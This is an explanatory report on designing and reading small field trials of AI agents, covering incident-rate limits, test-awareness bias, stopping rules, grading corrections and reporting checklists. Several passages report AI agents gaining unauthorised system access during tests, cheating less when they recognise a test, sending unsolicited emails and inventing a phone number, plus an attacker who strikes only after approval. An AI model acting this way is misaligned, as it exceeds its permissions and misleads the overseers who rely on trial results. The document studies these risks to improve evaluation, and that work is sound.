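A trial's conditions are often gentler than those of ordinary use. The agent may work on a copy of the database, with few permissions and an attentive user. If harm arises only in situations the trial left out, the trial sets no upper limit on its probability, however many runs it includes. UK AISI's exercise couldn't have affected outsiders without an internet connection, so a thousand clean runs without one would have given no warning of what happened once the connection was on. An update to the model also changes the conditions, so clean runs by the old version are evidence about the new one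 only if the team has some reason to think the two behave alike.

Missed incidents raise the limit in a simple way. If the team notices a share *s* of all incidents, the limit becomes:

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

If a team notices only half of all incidents, 20 runs with no noticed incidents are still consistent with a true incident rate of up to 28%. With a grader like the one that recognised only a fifth of known failure patterns, that limit rises to 70%. Some damage also appears only after the trial has ended. For example, a wrong tax rate might go unnoticed until a customer complains weeks later.

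Even a developer searching its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The automated search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company later found a fourth case among them. It then widened the scan to 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may also miss cases, even though it had tested the monitor on known examples.

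### Agents that suspect a test

Conditions can also differ because the agent notices that it is in a trial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested biases the result only if it changes what the agent does. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Correcting a test result for this effect requires knowing its direction and size.

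A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result, which the paper calls very tentative, comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work. But if an agent did harm in 34% of ordinary runs and 7% of runs it recognised as tests, it would have a 23% chance of completing a 20-run trial without incident if it recognised every run as a test. At its ordinary rate, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

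The bias can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose did. The rate moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail in a test where it would have made the right decision in ordinary work.

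Realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI's researchers simulated work at an AI company for this purpose, and that the models tested couldn't reliably tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. A field trial has the advantage that its tasks are real. The billing team can send its bug reports to the agent as usual and leave the word "trial" out of the instructions.

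### Behaviour that changes after approval

An attacker could exploit the difference between trial and use. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers someone who can interfere with an agent's inputs but waits to do so until the evaluator has approved the agent. Cars with defeat devices similarly met emissions limits only during tests.

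During the test, such an agent produces exactly the same kind of data as one that nobody is attacking, so no analysis of those data can tell the two apart. Suppose approval permits *H* further runs without inspection. Let *v* be the incident rate under attack, *p* the ordinary rate, and 1 − γ the chance that an agent nobody is attacking passes the test. The attacker can then cause at least this many extra incidents on average:

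*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 runs, incident rates of 20% and 1%, and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives about 180 incidents. It doesn't include the length of the test. A longer test reduces that number only because more agents fail it, including agents that nobody is attacking.

The argument makes the strong assumptions that the attacker knows when approval comes, keeps access afterwards and leaves no sign during the test, and that the evaluator never looks again or withdraws approval. In simulated banking tasks that met these conditions, the attack added about two security violations for every four tasks. When the evaluator kept monitoring and could permanently withdraw approval, violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule. Part of that fall may have occurred because agents without approval did fewer tasks.

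### Getting more from each run

A run without incidents doesn't show how likely the agent was to cause harm. Two tasks might both go well once, even though one of them would end badly in one run out of 50. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a query to a language model produces a given behaviour, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. It then estimates the risk in large-scale use from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

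They convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *q*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, they set *S* to 1/100,000, solve for ψ and convert the answer back to a probability.

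The researchers tested this method by using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20.

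The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. The experiments used single responses and multiple-choice questions instead of long agent tasks. A 20-task trial is also too small for the method, because the ten highest scores would be half of the data, and estimating each score could take a hundred runs or more.

Another approach is to choose situations in which an unsafe agent would probably fail and a safe one wouldn't. Kaur gives the example of a test that draws out harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The percentages in these examples are illustrative. To measure how often unsafe agents fail the test,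 the team needs a positive control, an agent already known to have the fault. The billing team could set up a practice database with a name similar to the live one's, and first check that an older agent that used to mix them up still does. The team also needs to know how often acceptable agents fail the same test, which is harder to establish.

#### Failures of a new kind

A team can often fix the failures it has seen, so it may care more about those it hasn't. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, now known as the Good-Turing estimator. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Among Devin's 14 failures in 20 tasks at Answer.AI, three involved nbdev and two were attempts at much the same job. If the other nine were each of a different kind, the chance that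 the 21st task would fail in a new way was about 9/20, or 45%.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, one that stays valid however often the team checks it. The procedure works like a series of bets that this chance is already below some level. Each run without a new kind of failure increases the winnings, and once they are large enough, the team can stop testing. They tried the procedure on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures an AI model had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

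Using a cheaper, less accurate labeller cut the number of verified labels to 896, but the test then needed 8,943 sessions. The guarantee also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. It requires the team to test the agent on the work it will get in use, or to correct for a known difference. It gives every failure equal weight, so a misplaced comma counts as much as a lost database. Li and colleagues point out that if an event could do unlimited damage and is too rare to appear in the sample, no sampling method can put an upper bound on its expected damage.

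### Aircraft and self-driving cars

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could demonstrate this by running the software. They also showed that if someone starts with no strong opinion about a program and it runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, with a uniform prior, an AI agent that has completed 20 runs without an incident has a 51% chance of completing 20 more without one.

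Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, whatever the rate is.

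Waymo has since covered distances on that scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so this mileage is enough to measure the rate of injury crashes. Even if there had been no deaths, it would only just reach the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. Waymo collected these miles largely by carrying passengers, and did the analysis itself.

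An agent's ordinary work can also provide enough runs. At 200 runs a week, a company would reach 2,995 in 15 weeks. It could then say with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 0.1%, provided that every run was free of incidents, the agent stayed the same throughout and somebody checked each run for damage.

### What a small trial can contribute

Twenty runs are a good way to find common failures. If an agent does harm in a fifth of its runs, a 20-run trial has a 99% chance of including at least one harmful run. The behaviour in UK AISI's incident was about that common, at a rate of nine in 43, so a 20-run trial with the same exercise and the internet connection left on would have had about the same chance of catching it.

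A trial can also test whether the team would notice an incident. Someone can plant harmless incidents, such as a deleted record in a practice database or a fake password in a log, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find all five planted incidents, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55% (a one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, finding no incidents in 20 runs would not rule out incident rates up to 25%. If the reviewers miss two of the five, the team has found a problem it can fix before the agent does real work. The planted incidents should resemble the ones the team is worried about, because a reviewer who spots a deleted record may still overlook a wrong tax rate.

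The logs can also provide examples for a wider safety argument that relies largely on limits to the agent's access. If the agent tried to open the live database and the permissions stopped it, the run had no incident, but the team has learnt that the agent will try and that the block works. A backup that somebody has successfully restored reduces the harm from a deletion, however often deletions happen. The team can consider this evidence alongside the 13.9% upper limit when it decides how much access to give the agent at the next stage.

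## Choosing the size and the stopping rule before the trial

A team usually needs to know whether an agent's success rate is high enough to act on, rather than the exact rate, and 20 tasks can sometimes settle that even when the confidence interval is 35 points wide. Cancer researchers face the same problem in phase II trials, which use a few dozen patients to test whether a new drug shrinks tumours often enough to justify a large trial. In *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989), Simon planned such trials around two response rates, one too low to be interesting and one high enough to pursue. Simon preferred this to aiming for a given precision because it makes researchers think about how the results will change their decision.

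### The success rate at which an agent pays

Suppose a success saves *b* hours compared with doing the task by hand, and a failed attempt costs *c* hours, mostly spent on writing the request and discovering that the work is no good. If the agent's success rate is *p*, the average gain per task is:

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The expected net benefit of using the agent is positive when its probability of success, *p*, is above the decision threshold *c* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the benefit of a success and *c* is the loss from a failure. If a success saves two hours and a failure wastes one, the threshold is one third.

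Devin succeeded on 3 of 20 tasks at Answer.AI. With a uniform prior, the probability that its true success rate is above one third is 4.6% (in a spreadsheet, 1 − BETA.DIST(1/3, 4, 18, TRUE)). The trial can't show whether Devin completes one task in 20 or one in four, but at either rate a team that needs one success in three to break even would lose time by using it. The table gives this probability for other trial results.

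| Successes in 20 tasks | Probability that the agent saves time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 7 | 60% |
| 9 | 88% |
| 11 | 98% |

Seven successes would be inconclusive. A team that could easily drop the agent later might still adopt it for the small expected gain of about five minutes per task, but one that would have to sign a yearly contract should run more tasks first.

Grading can matter more than extra tasks. If Devin's three inconclusive results were successes, the probability that its success rate is above the threshold rises from 5% to 42%. The time lost to a failure matters even more. If a failure loses only 15 minutes because the user gives up quickly, the threshold falls to 11%, and the probability that Devin is above it is 80%. The team should therefore time a few failures before it relies on a threshold. Because *b* and *c* are averages, an agent that succeeds on small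 jobs and fails on large ones can lose time even at a success rate above the threshold.

### An acceptance rule for 20 tasks

If a failure costs one and a half times as much as a success saves, the threshold is 60%. A team could then run 20 tasks and accept the agent if at least 16 succeed.

| True success rate | Chance that the team accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 75% | 41% |
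| 80% | 63% |
| 85% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% |

The team would rarely accept an agent that only breaks even or reject one that succeeds on 90% of tasks. Between those rates, the outcome depends heavily on luck. An agent with a true rate of 75% passes 41% of the time and one with 85% passes 83% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence of which one the team has. Telling them apart with error rates of 5% and 20% would take about 100 tasks. A small trial is enough here only because the team doesn't much mind whether it accepts or rejects agents in the middle.

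Moving the cut-off makes one error less likely and the other more likely. With a cut-off of 17, the team would accept a 60% agent only 1.6% of the time, but would reject a 90% agent 13% of the time instead of 4%.

The error rates also hold only if the grading is accurate. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60%, and lenient tests raise its measured rate by 24 percentage points, the average gap in METR's larger code-review study. Its chance of passing the trial then rises from 5% to 79%.

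The team can stop a 20-task trial at the fifth failure. The agent can then reach at most 15 successes, so stopping early doesn't change the decision or the error rates. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would need about 12 tasks on average instead of 20. A trial stopped this way always ends on a failure, which makes the raw success rate slightly too low. After seven successes in 12 tasks, dividing by 11 instead of 12 removes the bias and gives 64%.

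Stopping at the 16th success is equally safe but less useful. Simon's designs do not allow early acceptance, because researchers usually want to learn more about a drug that works. A team about to adopt an agent likewise has good reason to continue the trial, so that it can see a few more of the agent's failures.

### Why stopping at a good result inflates error

Suppose the team instead checks the results after 5, 10, 15 and 20 tasks and accepts the agent as soon as at least 80% have succeeded. The final check still requires 16 successes out of 20, but the chance of accepting an agent with a true success rate of 60% rises from 5% to 38%. Most of the increase comes from the first check, because such an agent completes at least four of its first five tasks 34% of the time. Each extra check adds a chance of accepting the agent on a lucky streak, and the team then never runs the tasks that would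 have corrected for it.

Collecting more data raises the chance of a false positive if the evaluator keeps checking the results. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a study of how to evaluate game-playing agents, used poker results to build 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries with a true effect of zero. An evaluator who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable one would have claimed an effect for 61% of the entries. Half of those claims would have come within the first 59 of an entry's 5,000 hands.

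Stopping early because the agent looks *bad* can make the team reject more good agents, but it can't increase false acceptances. Before the trial, the team can calculate how many more good agents it would reject.

### A two-stage plan

The 20-task rule lets through an agent with a true rate of 70% about a quarter of the time. A team that wants to exclude such an agent needs more tasks, but it can avoid running all of them on a poor one. In a two-stage design, the team runs *n*₁ tasks and stops if *r*₁ or fewer succeed. Otherwise it runs *n*₂ more and rejects the agent if *r* or fewer have succeeded in total. The chance of rejecting an agent with success rate *p* is:

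B(*r*₁; *n*₁, *p*) + Σ b(*x*; *n*₁, *p*) × B(*r* − *x*; *n*₂, *p*), summed from *x* = *r*₁ + 1 to the smaller of *n*₁ and *r*

Here b is the binomial probability of exactly *x* successes, and B is the probability of that many or fewer. The first term is the probability of rejection after the first stage. The sum covers agents that pass the first stage with *x* successes and then have too few in the second.

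Simon used a computer to search possible designs. The "optimal" design has the smallest average size when the drug is poor, while the "minimax" design has the smallest maximum size. In both, the two stages can be very unequal. To tell a 70% response rate from 90%, with error limits of 5% and 20%, the optimal design can end after six patients, while the minimax design runs 23 of its 26 patients before the first check. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* (Kim and Schell, 2019) therefore requires the first stage to include between a third and two-thirds of the patients, with at most a 10% chance of wrongly stopping there.

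| Design for 70% against 90% | Stop early at or below | Accept at or above | Average size at 70% | Chance of wrongly stopping a 90% agent early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, optimal | 4 of 6 | 23 of 27 | 14.8 | 11% |
| Simon, minimax | 19 of 23 | 22 of 26 | 23.2 | 19% |
| Kim and Schell | 8 of 11 | 24 of 28 | 16.3 | 9% |

The billing team could use the last of these plans as follows:

1. It draws 28 bugs at random and puts them in random order.
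2. It runs the first 11 and rejects the agent if eight or fewer succeed.
3. Otherwise, it runs the other 17 and accepts the agent if at least 24 of the 28 succeed.

An agent with a true success rate of 70% has a 69% chance of failing at the first stage and only a 4.2% chance of passing the whole trial. A 90% agent passes 82% of the time. Running all 28 tasks with the same final cut-off would raise that to 86%, so the early check lowers power by four percentage points, but it shortens the trial by almost 12 tasks on average when the agent's rate is 70%. Stopping as soon as the third failure occurs in the first 11 tasks, or the fifth failure overall, shortens the 70% agent's trial further, to an average of about 12 tasks run.

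The random order is essential. Simon warned that a very small first stage may be unwise when patients vary a lot, because the first few may be unlike the rest. If the team starts with the easiest bugs, almost any agent will pass the first stage.

Zhang and Yuan, in *Simon's Two-Stage Design*, provide a free online calculator that finds optimal and minimax designs for other pairs of rates.

### Sequential tests

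A sequential test allows a decision after any task. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. To choose between success rates of 60% and 90%, the team keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two rates predict the results so far. The ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. For error rates of at most about 5% in each direction, the team accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The team would therefore accept an agent that succeeds on its first eight tasks and reject one that fails its first three.

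This test takes about 11 tasks on average for a 60% agent and 13 for a 90% agent. That saves little compared with the 20-task rule, which takes about 12 and 18 tasks respectively if the team stops as soon as the outcome is certain. The sequential test also has no maximum length, and 17% of trials of a 90% agent would still be undecided after 20 tasks.

Larger trials have more to gain from stopping early. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports that Wald's sequential test used 78% fewer runs than fixed trials of about 100 runs per scenario, in experiments with five models and three kinds of agent task. The reduction is largest when the agent is clearly better or worse than both rates in the test. If its rate lies between them, the test can run for a long time, so Bhardwaj includes "inconclusive" as a possible verdict.

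Group sequential tests allow a fixed number of checks and apply a stricter cut-off at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the same cut-off at every check. With four checks, the two-sided cut-off is about 1.8% instead of 5%. The paper reports, from replayed results for 206 vision-language models, that stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points would save 80% of the evaluation cost. The method relies on the normal approximation and begins with 600 examples, so it isn't suitable for a field trial with a few dozen tasks.

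*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to add early stopping to almost any fixed test. After each result, the team assumes that the agent is no better than the lower rate and calculates the chance that the full trial would still end in acceptance. Under the 20-task rule, that chance starts at 5.1% for a 60% agent and on average neither rises nor falls from one task to the next. As a result, if the team accepts early only when the chance reaches 95%, the risk of false acceptance can't exceed 5.4%. But even an agent that never fails would need 14 tasks to pass early, so the method saves few tasks.

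Two stages suit most field trials better than pausing after every result. Simon chose two stages because doctors may need weeks to see whether a tumour has shrunk, which makes pausing after every patient impractical. Maintainers may also take days to review a fix, and one planned pause is much easier to organise than 20.

### Using earlier results as a prior

If a company has results from an earlier version of the agent, it can include them in a Bayesian calculation, but it should give them less weight than new results because the agent has changed.

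Suppose the team will adopt an agent if there is at least a 95% probability that its success rate exceeds 50%. The old version fixed 30 of 50 similar bugs, and the new one fixes 13 of 20.

| Weight of each old result | Prior | Probability that the new rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 91% |
| One fifth | Beta(7, 5) | 93% |
| Full | Beta(31, 21) | 97% |

Giving the old results full weight changes the decision, though nobody has shown that the two versions perform alike. The team should fix the weight before the trial and also report the probability without the old results. If the two probabilities lead to different decisions, as they do here, running ten more tasks is more convincing than arguing about the weight.

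Some sequential methods can use a prior without losing their statistical guarantees. *AnyRank* (2026), for example, can use a prior when ranking robot control policies and still control the error rate in small samples.

### Combining expert and automatic grading

Automated tests can grade hundreds of fixes cheaply but often pass unacceptable work. Prediction-powered inference combines them with a small random sample that experts grade. In the form suited to pass-or-fail results, the estimate is:

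θ = *y* + λ × (*t*_rest − *t*_sample)

Here *y* is the share of the sample that the experts accept, *t*_sample is the share of the same sample that passes the tests, and *t*_rest is the share of all the other fixes that passes. The difference between *t*_rest and *t*_sample shows whether the sample was easier or harder than the other fixes. λ is the weight given to that difference, and it depends on how well the tests predict the experts' verdicts.

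Suppose the agent works on 300 old bugs and maintainers grade a random 30 of its fixes. They accept 14, or 47%. All 14 passed the tests, as did seven of the rejected fixes, so 70% of the sample passed. Only 60% of the other 270 fixes passed. The sample was therefore easier than the rest, and with λ at 0.6, its best value for these data, the estimated acceptance rate falls to 41%.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert grades such a combination is worth:

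*N*_eff = *N*_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *N*_lab / *N*))

*N*_lab is the number of expert grades, *N* is the total number of fixes and ρ is the correlation between the test results and the expert grades. In the example, ρ² is 0.375 and the 30 expert grades give about as much precision as 45 would alone, which narrows the margin of error from about 18 points to 15. The gain is worthwhile if the 270 extra runs already exist. If the team has to pay for them, it would do better to have the maintainers grade 15 more fixes, which would take under four hours at 15 minutes each.

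Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades and a ρ² (the squared correlation between automatic and expert grades) of at least 0.4, and considers an automatic grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. In a large trial with a ρ² of 0.6, adding the automatic grades gives the same precision as more than doubling the number of expert grades. The experts must grade a random sample, and the team must not use that sample to improve the automatic grader, because the grader would then look more accurate on it than it is elsewhere.

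The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which two systems were equally good but an AI grader was biased. With pass-or-fail grades and a strong bias, uncorrected tests found a false difference about 37% of the time even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement that researchers usually call "almost perfect".

Prediction-powered inference also does better than the Rogan-Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on several hundred human choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using a random 10% of the choices to correct an AI grader. The prediction-powered intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. For some pairs, the intervals from uncorrected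 AI grades never contained the true rate.

### Choosing tasks that are likely to fail

A team that wants to find an agent's weaknesses can learn more from 20 runs by choosing difficult tasks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues tested this on ten agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026). In one method, a language model rated each task without access to the agents' results, using factors such as how hard the fault would be to locate and how much code would have to change. They then selected the tasks with the highest total ratings and compared this method with random selection, using the published results of 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified.

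| Selection of 100 tasks from 500 | Failures found | Error in the success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Rated hardest | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

For the median agent, the hardest tasks revealed almost twice as many failures as randomly chosen ones, but they cost more to run, and the success rate on them was a very poor estimate of the rate on the full benchmark. On a smaller benchmark of 50 tasks, the median agent failed all ten of the tasks rated hardest, compared with 7.2 of ten chosen at random.

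Selecting tasks across categories, such as repository and task length, sometimes gave a better estimate of the success rate than selecting them at random. The error was 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, but it was 13.8 points on a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

A team can sample more heavily from tasks it expects the agent to fail and still estimate the overall success rate if every task has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose a developer rates 40 of the billing team's 120 bugs as hard and 80 as easy. The team randomly draws 15 hard bugs and five easy ones, and the agent fixes six of the hard ones and four of the easy ones. The raw success rate is 50%. Weighting each group's success rate by its share of the 120 bugs gives (40 × 40% + 80 × 80%) / 120, or about 67%.

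The weighted estimate is less precise than one from a simple random draw, with a standard error of 12.6 points instead of 10.5, because five bugs have to represent two-thirds of the list. However, the team sees ten failures instead of the six or seven it could expect from a random draw. If it had taken only the 20 hardest bugs, no weighting could have recovered the overall rate, because the easy bugs would have had no chance of selection.

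The same caution applies to choosing which fixes the experts grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that the choice of tasks doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that sends only suspicious fixes to its experts breaks that assumption.

### Minimal designs for four decisions

A team needs the least evidence when deciding only whether to test an agent further. With one of Simon's designs, it can distinguish a 5% success rate from a 25% one using at most 17 tasks. The team stops if the first nine tasks all fail. Otherwise, it runs the other eight and tests the agent further only if at least three of the 17 succeed. Excluding its two early successes, Devin succeeded on at most two of 18 tasks, so it would have failed this test regardless of the order of the tasks.

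To decide whether to switch agents, the team can run the paired test as a race. Both agents try the same bugs, one at a time, and the team counts only the bugs that exactly one agent fixes. It switches if the new agent fixes nine of these before the present one fixes three. If the agents are equally good, the new one wins the race only 3.3% of the time. If the new agent alone fixes 30% of bugs and the present one alone fixes 5%, the new agent wins 80% of the time, and the race takes about 28 bugs on average. If the agents rarely differ, the race could last for months, so the team should set a limit of, say, 60 bugs and keep its present agent if neither has won by then.

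Unsupervised use needs evidence about rare damage, such as the 299 runs without an incident that bring the upper limit on the incident rate down to 1%. The team can collect these runs in ordinary work through a staged deployment, in which the agent gains freedom gradually:

1. A person approves every action. The team counts each harmful action that the person blocks as an incident, since nobody will be there to block it later.
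2. After 299 runs without a serious incident, the agent acts alone on work that the team can undo, and people check every run afterwards.
3. After a longer clean period, the agent also does work that is harder to undo, and people check a random sample of runs.

A serious incident at any stage sends the agent back to the previous stage. In the third stage, the number of checked runs limits how low an incident rate the trial can establish. If people check one run in ten, 3,000 runs provide only 300 checks, and even if they find no incidents, they can't rule out a rate of just under 1%.

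Monitoring involves checking the results repeatedly, so it needs a test that allows for repeated checks. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever someone decides to stop, and notes that companies already use tests based on them to decide on software releases. Changes to the agent need their own evidence. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the logs of 7,200 runs weren't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two stricter approval rules, because the logs didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

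The table gives a small trial design for each decision. The error rates are exact and one-sided, and they assume randomly chosen tasks, independent results and accurate grading.

| Decision | Tasks | Rule | Error rates | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the agent further | Up to 17 | Stop if the first nine fail; continue with at least three successes in 17 | A 5% agent passes 5% of the time, a 25% agent 81% | Whether it saves any time |
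| Adopt it for supervised use | Up to 20 | Accept with at least 16 successes; stop at the fifth failure | A 60% agent passes 5% of the time, a 90% agent 96% | Whether its rate is nearer 75% or 85%; how often it does rare damage |
| Switch agents | Up to 60, each tried by both agents | Switch if the new agent wins nine differing tasks before losing three | An equally good agent wins 3% of the time; one that wins six in seven differing tasks, 80% | How large the lead is |
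| Allow unsupervised use | The 20-task trial, then 299 supervised runs, then staged deployment with monitoring | Move to the next stage only without a serious incident; go back after one | An agent with a 1% incident rate gets through the 299 runs 5% of the time, one with a 0.1% rate 74% | Whether incidents are rarer than 1%; how the agent behaves when nobody approves its actions; whether later versions are as safe |

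## Reporting a trial and reading other people's

Other people will use a team's published trial to make their own decisions, so they need to know which agent and tasks the count covers and whose standard it is based on. Apart from the list of tasks, this information fits on one page. The table shows such a page for an invented trial by the billing team.

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
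| Fixed in advance | Plan dated 1 October: adopt the agent for supervised use if at least 16 of 20 fixes succeed | The team could otherwise have picked the cut-off to suit the result |
| Agent and dates | Product, model version and settings; 5 to 16 October 2026 | The vendor may have changed the agent since |
| Choice of tasks | Random draw of 20 from 120 eligible billing bugs, listed before the first run | The count applies only to work like this |
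| Task table | One row per bug, with the request as sent, the verdict and the reason | Readers can regrade tasks or leave some out |
| Success rule and grader | A maintainer, not told who wrote the fix, accepts it without rewriting it | Another grader might reach a different count |
| Human help | At most one answer per task; 14 successes without help and three with it | People may have done part of the work |
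| Repeated runs | None; two practice tasks, not counted | Several attempts at a task make success more likely |
| Exclusions | One bug that a colleague had already fixed, replaced from the reserve list | Dropped tasks may be failures |
| Result | 17 of 20, or 85% (exact 95% interval 62% to 97%) | The percentage alone looks too precise |
| Damage | Reviewers checked all 20 runs and found none (95% upper limit 13.9%) | A successful run can still do harm |
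| Cost | $140 in fees and nine hours of staff time, including reviews | An agent can succeed and still cost more than it saves |
| Logs | Kept for a year without customer data; outside reviewers can ask to see them | A verdict doesn't show how the agent reached its result |

The row on repeated runs matters because a team can make a mediocre agent look excellent by reporting only the best of several attempts at each task.

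Much of this page follows six recommendations from Kapoor and colleagues for open-world evaluations: state what ability the test measures, document human help, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent in real time, do dry runs first, and report the cost. Almost every published evaluation in their survey lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of cost alongside results. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and were not clearly related to task difficulty.

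A trial report should describe any monitoring and dry runs. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. If a monitor blocked such emails during a trial, a report that didn't mention the monitor would make the agent look safer than it was.

Logs are the hardest item for a company to publish, because they contain its code and perhaps its customers' data. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) suggests anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends keeping logs complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the run. Kapoor and colleagues note that even a careful reader can miss things in a very long log, which is a good reason to let a second group read it.

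A single verdict can also hide a mixed result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether the agent attempted a task, completed it technically, followed the applicable policies and passed an external check. The App Store agent passed Apple's review but arguably broke the rules by inventing a phone number.

### Guidance from medicine

CONSORT, a medical reporting checklist first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should include. Several studies have found that reports improved where researchers adopted it. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) adapts the list for pilot trials, which test whether a larger trial is feasible.

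Several of the 26 items on Eldridge and colleagues' checklist suit agent trials well. Researchers should explain why they chose the number of participants, give the trial's dates, account for everyone who dropped out, and say where readers can find the original plan. A published plan makes it harder to report only the measurements that came out well. Eldridge and colleagues also ask researchers to report each result with the right denominator. A study of an artery stent, for example, reported success in 30 of 30 patients, but in 29 of 31 attempts to implant the device. An agent trial with repeated runs should likewise report results by task and by run.

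They also ask for the criteria, set beforehand, for going ahead with the larger trial. In one pilot, the criterion was that at least half of the family practices contacted would take part, but only 24% did. The researchers concluded that they should change the plan, not abandon the trial. That may have been reasonable, and readers could judge for themselves because the researchers had published the 50% target.

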